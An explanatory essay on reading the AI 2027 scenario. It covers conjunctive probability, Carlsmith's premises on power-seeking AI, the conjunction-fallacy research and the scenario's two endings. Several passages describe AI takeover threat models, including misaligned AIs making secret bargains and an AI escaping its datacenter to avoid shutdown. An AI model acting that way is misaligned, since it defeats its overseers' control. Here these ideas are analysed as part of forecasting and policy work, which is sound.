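In his AXRP interview, Lifland said AI 2027 got more attention than the team had expected, perhaps at the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. Most of it was positive, and he was pleased that some people who disagreed with the scenario still found it worth reading. He thought many readers had moved in the right direction, toward believing that AGI could come quickly. People who entered AI safety because of the scenario probably also understood the threat more clearly than if they had entered another way.

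He was less happy with the fixation on the year. Lifland admitted that the title had contributed to it, but more people focused on the date than the team had expected, and some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median. Journalists also credited Kokotajlo with Lifland's forecasts, although the label next to the graphs had the right name. In January 2026, nine months after publication, the AI Futures Project was still correcting common misunderstandings about its timelines. The fixation is unfortunate for policy because an official who takes the story to be a bet on 2027 can forget about it once the year passes quietly, even though the question that troubled Vance would be just as hard in 2030.

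Lifland was most disappointed that so little good work built on the scenario. Critics found real problems in the timelines model, and the team changed it in response. People also submitted alternative scenarios, but he found these less exciting than he had hoped, especially given how many people had read the original. Officials who wanted to compare AI 2027 with an equally detailed story built on different assumptions therefore had few to choose from. In July 2026 the team published another such story, AI 2040: Plan A. Lifland had described it beforehand as at least partly a recommendation, in which the American government acts as the team hopes it would.

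## Estimate how likely a many-step story is

An official can find every step of AI 2027 plausible and still be wrong to think the whole story likely. A story with many events is a conjunction, a claim that several things all happen, and a conjunction can never be more probable than any one of its parts. In symbols, P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B). Every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens, so adding B to a story can lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. (Experiments show that people often judge otherwise when the added detail is vivid.)

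The chain rule gives the size of the drop:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

"P(B given A)" means the chance of B if A has happened, which can be very different from the chance of B as things look today. Suppose A and B each have a 50 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance that both happen is 25 percent. If B follows A nine times out of ten, that chance is 45 percent, and if A rules B out, it is zero.

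The chain rule lets you multiply the probabilities of a story's steps even when the steps are correlated, as long as each probability is conditional on the steps before it. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and got 0.4 percent. When a commenter objected that this required the steps to be independent, they agreed that the steps were strongly correlated but replied that they had allowed for this. They gave chip production a 46 percent chance of growing enough, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. Without that assumption their forecast would have been much lower, since few companies would build so many chip factories for an AI that didn't work.

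### The exact story and the futures like it

Here is a six-step story with invented numbers:

| Step | Chance, given all the earlier steps | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| Companies automate most AI research within ten years | 0.7 | 70% |
| Superintelligence follows | 0.6 | 42% |
| Its developers cannot reliably control it | 0.5 | 21% |
| A rival state has stolen a recent version | 0.7 | 14.7% |
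| The leading company is less than three months ahead | 0.6 | 8.8% |
| Officials see a warning and vote to carry on | 0.5 | 4.4% |

Every step is at least as likely as not, yet the complete story has only about a 4.4 percent chance.

Now suppose a government is deciding whether to pay for inspectors and equipment that could shut down an AI its developers had lost control of. These would be useful in any future where the first three steps happen, whether or not there is a theft, a close race or a vote. The relevant probability for this policy is therefore 21 percent, and the full story's 4 percent chance is not a reason to dismiss it. The 4 percent figure applies to policies that work only if all six steps happen.

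Planning a strategy requires estimating the probability of the class of futures a story represents, which is different from the probability of the exact story. Working out which steps a policy depends on is a separate problem, but once they are known, their combined probability is easy to calculate if they all come at the start of the chain.

The estimate is harder if the policy skips a step in the middle. Suppose another policy needs the first three steps and a close race, whether or not a theft happens. The 0.6 for a close race assumes a theft. Without one, the chance might be only 0.2. Weighting the two cases gives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, so the chance that this policy's conditions are met is 0.21 × 0.48, or about 10 percent. Crossing out the theft and multiplying the other numbers would give almost 13 percent.

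### The multiple-stage fallacy

Breaking a story into steps can also make it look much less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, named this error the multiple-stage fallacy in March 2016. His example was a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50 percent chance at each stage, and so about a 2 percent chance overall.

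By late March, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75 percent. This gap is better evidence of a mistake than the nomination is, because things with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that Silver's low starting figure may have been reasonable. The more likely error was to think that Trump would still face even odds at each remaining stage after passing four, since anyone who gets that far is probably a stronger candidate than the forecaster had assumed.

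The main error Yudkowsky describes is setting the conditional probabilities too low. He thinks even people who know the chain rule find this hard to avoid, because imagining a surprise changes our minds much less than living through one. Another error is ignoring alternative routes to the same outcome. Silver's last stage was a fight at the convention, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates beforehand.

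The number of stages also matters, since people tend to give middling probabilities and a skeptic can always think of another stage. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue about AI risk, illustrates this with a claim whose correct probability is 90 percent, split into two dozen parts. Someone who gives each part 95 percent, which sounds generous, ends up with 29 percent for the whole. To get back to 90 percent, they would have to give each part about 99.6 percent, which few people would be willing to do.

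A long list of steps can also count the same obstacle twice. One reader of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noticed that they gave the necessary algorithms a 60 percent chance of arriving in time, which apparently already allowed for everything that goes wrong in complicated projects. Later steps then lowered the estimate again because the algorithms might not work fast enough.

The chain rule is true and the errors come from using it badly, so Yudkowsky goes too far in advising against this style of reasoning altogether. In the discussion of his post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. Yudkowsky had also ridiculed Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that his numbers were conditional and that he had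 left out other routes because he thought one was by far the most likely. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error. A writer who wants an event to look likely can list many ways it could happen. Giving ten independent routes a 10 percent chance each implies a 65 percent chance that at least one happens, but if the accurate figure for each was 3 percent, the total should have been 26 percent.

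### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-documented dispute over this method concerns an April 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked how likely it was that by 2070, AI systems seeking power for themselves would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's prospects. He considered AI that makes plans, understands how power is useful, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

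Several people answered the same questions, including Aschenbrenner, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who later wrote the best-known AGI stories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also gave his numbers, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021).

| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
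| Such AI is possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 25% | 65% | 77% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 40% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 20% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
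| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.5% | 30% | 44% | 69% |

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo never differ by as much as a factor of five on any one premise, but their products differ by a factor of more than eighty because modest disagreements multiply. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65 percent, which is higher than his product. An overall estimate can include catastrophes in which one of the premises fails, for example because someone deploys a dangerous system by accident.

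Soares thought Carlsmith's 5 percent depended too much on the form of the argument. If people try to sound reasonably uncertain and give each of n steps about even odds, the answer will be close to 1 in 2^n whatever the subject. Carlsmith's answer falls between the results for six steps (1.6 percent) and three (12.5 percent). Soares also said the method favors whichever outcome doesn't require every step. To show this, he treated survival as the outcome with many steps, supposing that humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Chances of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which sound just as reasonable, would leave only a 22.5 percent chance of surviving.

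Carlsmith replied that some claims really are conjunctions, and that multiplying the probabilities of their parts is then correct. His example was a prediction that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He doubted that survival was like this, since people might survive with less than twenty years, or with a mediocre research culture if the problem is easy. He also thought three premises were about the minimum for his own argument: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail at it.

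Soares's general warning is sound, but it explains only a small part of the disagreement. He got 77 percent for a three-premise version of the argument and 69 percent for the six-premise version. These quick estimates suggest that the extra steps lowered his answer by eight points. Carlsmith got 5 percent from the same six premises, and the gap between that and Soares's 69 percent comes from their different beliefs about AI. To judge who is right, a reader has to examine the premises, especially how hard alignment is and whether people would respond to early disasters.

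The two did agree that a hidden common cause can make several steps happen or fail together. Carlsmith thought a good argument should make such a cause a separate premise, and suggested a fast takeoff as one candidate. In an invented example, a fast takeoff has a 40 percent chance. Each of three later steps has an 80 percent chance if the takeoff is fast and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. Each step then has a 50 percent chance overall, so someone who ignored the connection would calculate a 12.5 percent chance that all three happen. The correct figure is 0.4 × 0.8³ + 0.6 × 0.3³, or about 22 percent.

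In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Modest changes to the premises can produce a shift that large. For instance, raising the first five to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent (illustrative figures, not his revised ones) would double the product. He had said from the start that the numbers were unstable, and that low and high guesses for the premises gave anything from about 1 to 40 percent. An estimate like this therefore gives little support to a strategy that makes sense at 10 percent but not at 5.

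### Why an unlikely story can still be useful

Any exact finishing order in a horse race is unlikely beforehand, including the one that happens. Similarly, history will include unlikely events whichever way it goes, as Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. A tiny chance of coming true as written therefore doesn't by itself count against AI 2027.

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary by one of its researchers, disagrees with much of the story but accepts its general picture. The commentator expected several American companies to be nearly tied, with no single leader like OpenBrain. They doubted that China would have stolen Agent-2 by February 2027, and thought September was too early for Agent-4. But they agreed that there was a strong chance of everyone being effectively dead within six years, and expected people to lose control mostly in 2028. Someone with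 these views would give the exact story almost no chance of happening, but would still think the broader class of futures it represents is likely.

To argue against the class, a critic has to show that one of its necessary steps is improbable, or that other kinds of futures are more likely. Its supporters also have to give reasons to think it likely. They can't support AI 2027 by pointing out that all detailed futures are improbable, because the same defense would work for a story about benevolent aliens.

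A low probability is a more serious defect in a plan than in a forecast. If a plan works only when ten particular things go right, the chain rule gives its chance of success. Marius Hobbhahn first thought that AI 2040: Plan A needed too many improbable things to go right. He later decided that this reflected how hard the problem is and that it was still the best plan available. He may be right, but the best available plan can still be likely to fail.

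### A procedure for estimating the class

1. Write down the class in a sentence, leaving out anything the policy doesn't need. For a policy drawn from AI 2027, it might be: "By 2035, companies have automated AI research, and the resulting systems pursue goals that their developers cannot correct." Include a date and make the terms clear enough that people could later agree on whether it had happened.

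2. Estimate the probability of that sentence directly, before breaking it up, and keep the number for comparison.

3. Break the sentence into as few steps as it really has, usually two to four. At each one, imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, and ask what the world must be like for that to be so. If one cause would affect several steps, estimate them separately with and without it, then weight the two results by how likely the cause is.

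4. Add the other routes. In the example, developers might lose control of AI that people had built without automated research. If the policy would help there too, the sentence in the first step was too narrow and needs rewriting. Count only cases that the main chain leaves out, so that nothing goes in twice.

5. Estimate the opposite outcome in the same way, as a series of things that would have to go right. Suppose the first chain gives 20 percent for losing control and the second gives 30 percent for keeping it. Half of the probability is then missing, and at least one chain has steps that are too pessimistic or routes that are missing.

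6. Compare the results with the direct estimate and revise whichever seems worse founded. Keep a range, and check whether the policy would still be worth its cost at both ends. If the range is 10 to 35 percent and the inspectors are worth paying for at 10, there is no need to settle on a single number. If they are worth it only above 25, look for evidence on the step that moves the total most.

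## Correct for the effect of vivid detail on belief

Most officials who estimate the probability of a future like AI 2027 will already have read the scenario. This is a problem because a concrete story can raise a reader's estimate without giving them new evidence. People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

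### Linda and the forecasters

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 students a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and took part in antinuclear protests. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

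The students seem to have answered the question about probability by judging how well each statement fit Linda. Feminism fits the description and bank work does not, so adding feminism makes the statement a better match. When the researchers left out the description and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone avoided the mistake. In Linda's case, extra detail made a statement seem more likely only when it fit what the students already knew about her.

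The mistake was hard to get rid of. When the first statement said that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement, 57 percent still rated it less likely than the statement that she is both a bank teller and active in the movement. When students chose which statement to bet on for $10, 56 percent picked the one that said she is both. Even among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the error.

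An experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 is more relevant to people who use scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations, both in that year. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more.

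The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the break alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the break together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high answers.) Forecasters judged the longer story more than three times as likely as one of its own parts. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but the two averages cannot both be right.

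The experiment doesn't show which group's estimate was wrong. Mentioning Poland may have made the second group's estimate too high, or the first group may have failed to think of any way a break could happen, in which case 0.14 percent was too low. Similarly, if someone's estimate of the chance of losing control of AI rises from 1 percent to 15 percent after reading AI 2027, the vivid detail may have swayed them too much, or they may not have thought of any way it could happen before reading the story. In the second case, automatically lowering the estimate would be a mistake.

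Details that supply a cause are especially effective at making an event seem likely. In another test, students gave a 3.1 percent chance to a California earthquake causing a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people. Others gave only a 2.2 percent chance to a flood drowning that many anywhere in North America, from any cause. Motives have a similar effect. When some students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a smuggler, 23 percent thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. The figure was 50 percent when the statement added that he killed the employee to prevent a conversation with the police.

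AI 2027 often gives motives for what its characters do, such as when its President turns down a treaty because America is winning. That reason makes the refusal easier to believe, but the President is less likely to refuse for that particular reason than to refuse for any reason.

### Imagining an outcome

One possible explanation for this effect comes from *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981), which suggested that people often judge how likely an outcome is by imagining the situation and noticing how easily events lead there. This mental shortcut, which they called the simulation heuristic, resembles running a computer model from a chosen starting point.

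Kahneman and Tversky's experiments suggest that people imagine some changes to an event more easily than others. Students read about a man who died in a collision at an intersection, and wrote how his family would finish the thought "If only...". When he had driven home by an unusual route, the most common answer was to change the route. When he had taken his regular route but left work early, far fewer students changed the route. No one wrote that he would have lived if he had arrived two or three seconds sooner. Students undid the accident by making something unusual normal, which Kahneman and Tversky compared to skiing downhill, and rarely by adding something unusual, an "uphill" change.

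On this account, a convincing scenario runs mostly downhill from the present to its ending. AI 2027 built its scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, which is a good way of producing such a story. Kahneman and Tversky also observed informally that how plausible a scenario seems depends much more on its weakest link than on how many links it has. Suppose one story has ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance given the earlier ones, and another has two steps with chances of 90 and 60 percent. The second story has the weaker link, but its overall chance is 54 percent, compared with about 35 percent for the first.

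They proposed two further biases as hypotheses, without data. People may underestimate the likelihood of outcomes that come from slow, incremental change, because dramatic events make better turning points in a story. People may also overrate an outcome with one plausible path compared with an outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. If so, readers will give too much weight to a future with a theft, a leaked memo and a 6–4 vote, and too little to one in which dozens of small delays add up.

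Merely imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Having students also explain the imagined result made no further difference. In a second experiment, with 93 students, those who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict that it would be invited to a major bowl game, but Carroll found no effect on their predictions of its season record.

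*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes similar findings by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter from 1982. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Imagining also affected behavior, as homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. But the effect depends on how easy the imagining is. As the 2012 paper's title indicates, picturing a disease can also make catching it seem less likely.

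### Whether a label weakens the effect

AI 2027 has many disclaimers, which may be meant to keep readers from believing it too much. The nearest evidence on whether disclaimers work comes from research on fiction. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) used 15 questions about attention, emotion and mental images to measure readers' absorption in a story. In the first three experiments, students read a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Some were told that it was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story. In the third experiment, a further group was told that it was a doctor's dream.

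Readers who were more absorbed in the story held beliefs closer to the ones it implied. Across the three experiments, they thought such violence was more common and the world less just. In the second experiment, students circled anything in the text that seemed false. The more absorbed half drew 4.1 circles on average, compared with 10.5 for the less absorbed half. The label generally made no difference to absorption or beliefs.

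That result is weakened because many students misremembered the label. In the third experiment, 91 of 269 got it wrong. Among students who remembered correctly, the few differences between groups were inconsistent. The fiction group's beliefs were closer to the story on one measure in the first experiment, while the nonfiction group's were closer on two measures in the second.

In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock made students confirm the label before reading a new story, about a starving boy and his dog who are adrift on an ice floe and resist the urge to kill each other for food. This time all but 11 of 165 students remembered the label, but it still had no detectable effect on their beliefs about loyalty and friendship. The story did affect those beliefs, with its readers averaging 4.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.50 for people who had read an unrelated story or none.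 Absorption seems to have been part of the cause. Students who had to hunt for words too hard for a fourth grader were less absorbed and averaged 4.65, compared with 4.86 for those who read normally.

A reader could therefore understand that AI 2027 is only one possible future and still come away believing much of what it implies. But "fiction" is a weak disclaimer, because it means that the events did not happen, which is compatible with malls being dangerous and friends being loyal. The note that AI 2027's authors added in November 2025 directly contradicts a belief that readers might form, by explaining that their medians were later than 2027. Green and Brock did not test a correction like that. It would probably do more good than a "fiction" label, at least for the date, but it could not help people who had read the story in the seven months before the note appeared.

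### The skeptics

In 1982, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments on whether vivid writing is more persuasive and found little evidence that it is. Most studies that presented the same information in a vivid and a dull form found no difference in people's judgments. The main exception was that individual case histories often had more influence than statistics. So when Scott Alexander rewrote AI 2027 to make it readable, he may have won it many more readers without making each of them much more convinced. The effects that Tversky, Kahneman and Carroll found come from details that fit, supply a reason or make an outcome easier to imagine, rather than from lively prose in general.

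Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig object to how psychologists interpret the Linda problem. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible or believable. Someone who assumes that the experimenter described Linda for a reason may sensibly choose the statement that uses the description. In their view, people do much better when asked about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are bank tellers and feminists.

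Hertwig and Kahneman later tested this disagreement together in an "adversarial collaboration", with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Their results, published in 2001, did not clearly support either side. Asking about frequencies did not always eliminate the error, but the wording made a difference, and the two still disagreed about what the findings meant.

The objection is much stronger against Linda than against the Istanbul experiment. The forecasters chose from a list of percentages, so they were unlikely to read "probability" as "plausibility". Each also saw only one version, so nobody could take "a break in relations" to mean "a break without an invasion". Tversky and Kahneman ran another test that avoided the word "probability". They asked 125 students to pick one of several color sequences and offered them $25 if it came up in rolls of a die. Sixty-five percent picked a sequence that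 was the same as another option but with an extra roll at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one also won.

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that forecasters may have made a different mistake, letting their estimate for an invasion and a break together drift up toward the higher chance of a break if an invasion happened. Readers of AI 2027 can easily make the same mistake, going from "if all this happened, the committee might well vote to continue" to "this might well happen".

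Costello and Watts (2012) propose in *Surprisingly Rational* that the fallacy arises because people follow probability theory but make random memory errors. In their model, a person estimates an event's chance by counting remembered cases and has a small probability, d, of misreading each one. If the correct answer is P, the average estimate is P + d − 2dP. Suppose that P is 30 percent for one event and 28 percent for that event combined with another, that d is 10 percent, and that the person remembers 100 cases. The average estimates are then 34 and 32.4 percent, but single estimates typically miss these averages by about three points. Even if vivid detail has no effect on the person's judgment, they will rate the combination as more likely than the single event about three times in ten.

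Random errors could explain many individual mistakes, but not the Istanbul result. If d is the same for both events and below one-half, the less probable event will also have the lower average estimate. The forecasters' average for the less probable event was instead three times as high, a gap that chance would not easily produce. Random errors could account for it only if the longer description caused more of them.

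It remains unclear how common the fallacy is outside the laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce it and warned against using them to estimate its frequency. In *Analyzing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024), Veloz and Sobetska went through 4,080 articles that had cited the 1983 paper by 2016. They found 272 with experiments on probability estimates, of which only 37 reported the estimates in full. Almost none of those data concerned events with a probability below 10 percent, the range that includes most of the specific details in a long scenario.

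### What carries over to a long scenario

None of these experiments used a text like AI 2027. The forecasters read one sentence, and the story about the mall was nine pages long. More importantly, the sentence about Poland gave the forecasters no evidence, while AI 2027 comes with trend data, sources and arguments. A reader who becomes more worried after studying its takeoff forecast may therefore be responding sensibly. The experiments give more reason to distrust a change of mind that comes from details with no argument behind them, such as the month of the theft or the vote count.

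A reader's own knowledge may offer some protection. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, report newer research in which absorbed readers kept thinking about themselves and the real world. They suggest that readers may become critical when a story contradicts their experience. A procurement officer might doubt how OpenBrain gets its military contract. But nobody has experience of an AI that speeds up research fiftyfold, so this protection is weakest in the part of the story that matters most for strategy.

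### Three corrections

The first correction is for readers to write down the claim, a date, a probability and their main reasons for it before reading the scenario. Afterward, they make a new estimate and list the facts and arguments that changed it. If the list contains only scenes from the story, the new probability should stay close to the original. If it contains a route to the outcome that they had never considered, a higher probability may be justified.

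It may be too late for that, but an office can still copy the Istanbul experiment. One group estimates the chance that developers will have lost control of an advanced AI by 2035. A second group estimates the chance that this will happen after a Chinese theft and a close race. If the second group's average is higher, the two groups should compare their reasons.

The second correction, which has the most direct experimental support, is to estimate the bare claim separately from the story. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had suffered one. Sixty-five percent of the students wrongly gave a higher figure for the second question. The error rate fell to 31 percent among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. It was 25 percent when students estimated numbers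 out of 100 men instead of percentages, and 11 percent with both changes.

A reader can apply this to a scenario by imagining 100 ways the next ten years could go, given what is known today, and estimating in how many companies automate AI research, in how many China steals a leading model, and in how many both happen. The third number cannot be larger than either of the others, and an error is easy to spot when the three are side by side. This may work less well than it did for heart attacks, because that survey covered many real men and only one future will happen.

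The third correction is to write a rival story that starts from the same facts and has as many dates, names and motives, but ends differently. If Kahneman and Tversky were right about dramatic events, a slow story is a good rival to AI 2027. In one version, OpenBrain's agents write nearly all its code by late 2027, but large experiments still take weeks to run. A chip shortage delays the work by four months and a lawsuit delays it by three. DeepCent catches up by hiring well. AIs don't take over most research until 2033, and no single vote decides the outcome.

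The rival story may be harder to write, which will probably make its outcome seem less likely, as with the disease that is hard to picture. That difficulty is a poor reason to dismiss it, because AI 2027 also went through many restarts before its story ran smoothly. Having two stories doesn't make each one 50 percent likely, either. It helps to estimate the bare claim again after writing the rival. If the estimate drops from 40 percent to 20 percent, much of the original confidence probably came from having imagined only one future, and planning for the whole range is safer than picking either number.

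## Ask what a choice between race and slowdown leaves out

AI 2027 lets readers choose between two endings after the committee's vote in October 2027. Comparing the endings can only rank the policies that the authors wrote up, so it doesn't show that a government should do whatever the people in the better one did. A reader also needs to know how the authors arrived at these two endings and which others they left out.

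### How AI 2027 came to have two endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues added the hopeful branch only after finishing the race ending. Lifland said on AXRP that the team wanted to show what success would require and which decisions separate it from disaster. He said they also worried that publishing only the race ending, in which almost everyone dies, would make them seem more confident than they were.

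The team had also tried to write a scenario with a much longer slowdown, and one author outlined the abandoned version in an online discussion. In it, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop after finding strong evidence of misalignment. Their governments sign a treaty that pauses smarter-than-human AI, and enforce it by controlling computing power. Researchers then take one to twenty years, or longer, to solve alignment, and a large share of humanity gets a say in what the resulting AI is for. The team liked this future much better than the one it published, but couldn't make it feel realistic.

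Lifland thought the failure suggested how hard the geopolitics would be if alignment needed a lot of time. It is some evidence of that, but not very strong, because big reversals of policy usually sound unrealistic beforehand. In 1980, a story in which a Soviet leader lets the republics break away would have sounded absurd.

### What the endings share

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
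| American lead at the vote | Two months | Two months |
| Leading American project | OpenBrain alone | OpenBrain alone, with its rivals' compute |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| China wants a slowdown | November 2027; the President refuses | December 2027; the diplomats agree on nothing |
| Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Robot production | A million a month by the end of 2028 | Forecast to reach a million a month by mid-2028 |
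| US-China deal | The AIs arrange it in 2029 | The AIs arrange it in July 2028 |
| American AI | Misaligned | Aligned, though nobody can be sure |
| Result | Almost everyone dies in 2030 | People survive, and a small committee controls the AIs |

The race and slowdown endings have a lot in common, though the two policies sound like opposites. The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months, and factories may even produce robots sooner than in the race ending. Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that both endings lead to a race with China and a frantic arms buildup. Neither includes a slowdown of several years.

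The branch point works a little like an experiment in which a researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. It can help with the narrow question of whether a company with a two-month lead should keep using an AI that seems to be working against it. It can't show whether the country should have had a single dominant company or let AI research go so fast, because those things are the same in both branches.

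Comparing the two endings also fails to isolate the effect of the vote, because they soon differ in other ways. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and the President merges the American labs, and neither happens in the race ending. A reader could credit humanity's survival to the researchers, the merger or luck as easily as to the vote.

Both endings of AI 2027 are also set in a world where a few months of serious work can solve alignment. The scenario has no ending in which alignment takes years, or in which it needs no special effort. If it took three years, OpenBrain, which has already lost its lead by December 2027, would have to keep waiting while DeepCent pulled ahead with a misaligned AI. If alignment needed no special effort, a possibility that Alexander told Patel he had not ruled out, racing would have produced an obedient superintelligence, and the main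 danger would be the people giving it orders.

### A green button and a red one

The AI 2027 website puts the good ending behind a green button and the bad one behind a red button. One critic argues that this makes the scenario an advocacy document, whatever its authors say. The critic says the layout pushes readers to think that the White House should centralize compute and bring in outside oversight, and that the story is concrete enough for a vice president to imagine doing it. The critic still liked the format and wanted more researchers to copy it. The day after publication, the blogger Sergey made a similar complaint in *LessDoom*, expecting most people to ignore the disclaimers when one ending is abundance and the other is extinction.

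The AI Futures Project can fairly reply that it does think the committee should vote to slow down, so the green button matches its view of that decision. But the color applies to the whole ending behind the button, including the merger of the labs and a President who rejects a compromise with China in favor of "We win, they lose". The project itself describes that ending as muddling through with luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

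The slowdown ending is hardly an outcome to aim for. Rodriguez and Cox summarize the race ending as human extinction and the slowdown ending as an irreversible concentration of power. "Irreversible" is a little too strong, since the scenario leaves open whether the committee gives up control, but a reader who sees only a green ending and a red one could easily miss the concentration of power.

It is unclear how much the buttons affect readers' policy views. Neither critic offers evidence that the buttons changed anyone's mind, and Vance, who had read the scenario, answered a question about pausing by worrying about China. If the buttons do have an effect, the earlier experiments on fiction give some reason to doubt that disclaimers would cancel it. Researchers could easily test for an effect by showing some readers the colored buttons and others two plain links, then asking both groups what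 the government should do.

Max Harms, who wrote MIRI's commentary on the scenario, objects instead that the race ending is the only realistic path. Harms calls the slowdown ending "an exercise in hope", full of wildly optimistic miracles. Harms argues that Agent-4 would probably have read AI 2027, so it would know that a committee might shut it down and would escape its datacenter beforehand. Harms also expects a country that rolls back its models to be overtaken. If both countries paused, enthusiasts would take the models elsewhere and start again, so only a global moratorium seems likely to work.

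Any illustration of success will include events that a skeptic finds unlikely. Harms accepts this and thinks hopeful scenarios are good as long as the authors label them as such, which these authors mostly did. The objection still matters for strategy because, if Harms is right, the vote is a choice between disaster and a slowdown that is unlikely to work. Slowing down could be the better choice even then, but a government would have much more reason to look for a third option.

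### Options that neither ending tries

One option this choice leaves out is regulating at home first. In the months before the vote, the fictional White House tightens export controls and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees. Congress responds to the leaked memo with subpoenas and, in the slowdown ending, some payments to displaced workers, but it never passes a law limiting how companies train AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast in August 2026 that he possibly regrets a similar gap in AI 2040: Plan A, where little of importance happens before a deal with China. He disagrees with China hawks who say that America can't restrain its companies until China does the same. He thinks there is already demand for regulation at home, and that China is more likely to agree to a system that the United States has begun to use.

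The choice between race and slowdown also leaves out an earlier agreement. American diplomats in the story consider arms control in August 2027, but officials prefer to increase their lead. By September, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, it would make about thirteen years' worth of progress during three months of negotiation.

Verification would also take time. In an appendix, the AI Futures Project describes several ways to check that neither side cheats. Inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off, which is simple and reliable but very expensive. Or each country could register its chips and let the other monitor them through tamper-resistant hardware. Some secret datacenters would probably escape notice, but one with 5 percent of the earlier compute could do research only about 5 percent as fast. The project concludes that the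 main obstacle is political. But when the AIs in the scenario arrange a treaty in July 2028, replacing the chips takes several months. Governments that wait for a crisis like the one in October 2027 may not have that long, so the monitoring equipment would need to be in place already.

The authors could also have written about several leading companies. Lifland said on AXRP that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they started in early 2024, so they assumed one leader. The race looked closer by the time of publication, but changing the story would have meant rewriting much of it. He expects a close race to change a good deal:

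- Companies would have less time to keep a new model to themselves before releasing it, so the public would know more about what AI can do.
- They would be racing one another as well as China, and might trust each other too little to slow down.
- Power would be less concentrated, unless the government picked a favorite and helped it crush the rest.
- Some companies' AIs might be aligned and others not.

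Sergey thinks the last point could protect people, because a misaligned AI would have to hide its plans from its rivals' AIs or win them over. That may be right, but in both endings the American and Chinese AIs strike a secret bargain despite having different goals. More AIs would make such a bargain harder to arrange but wouldn't rule it out.

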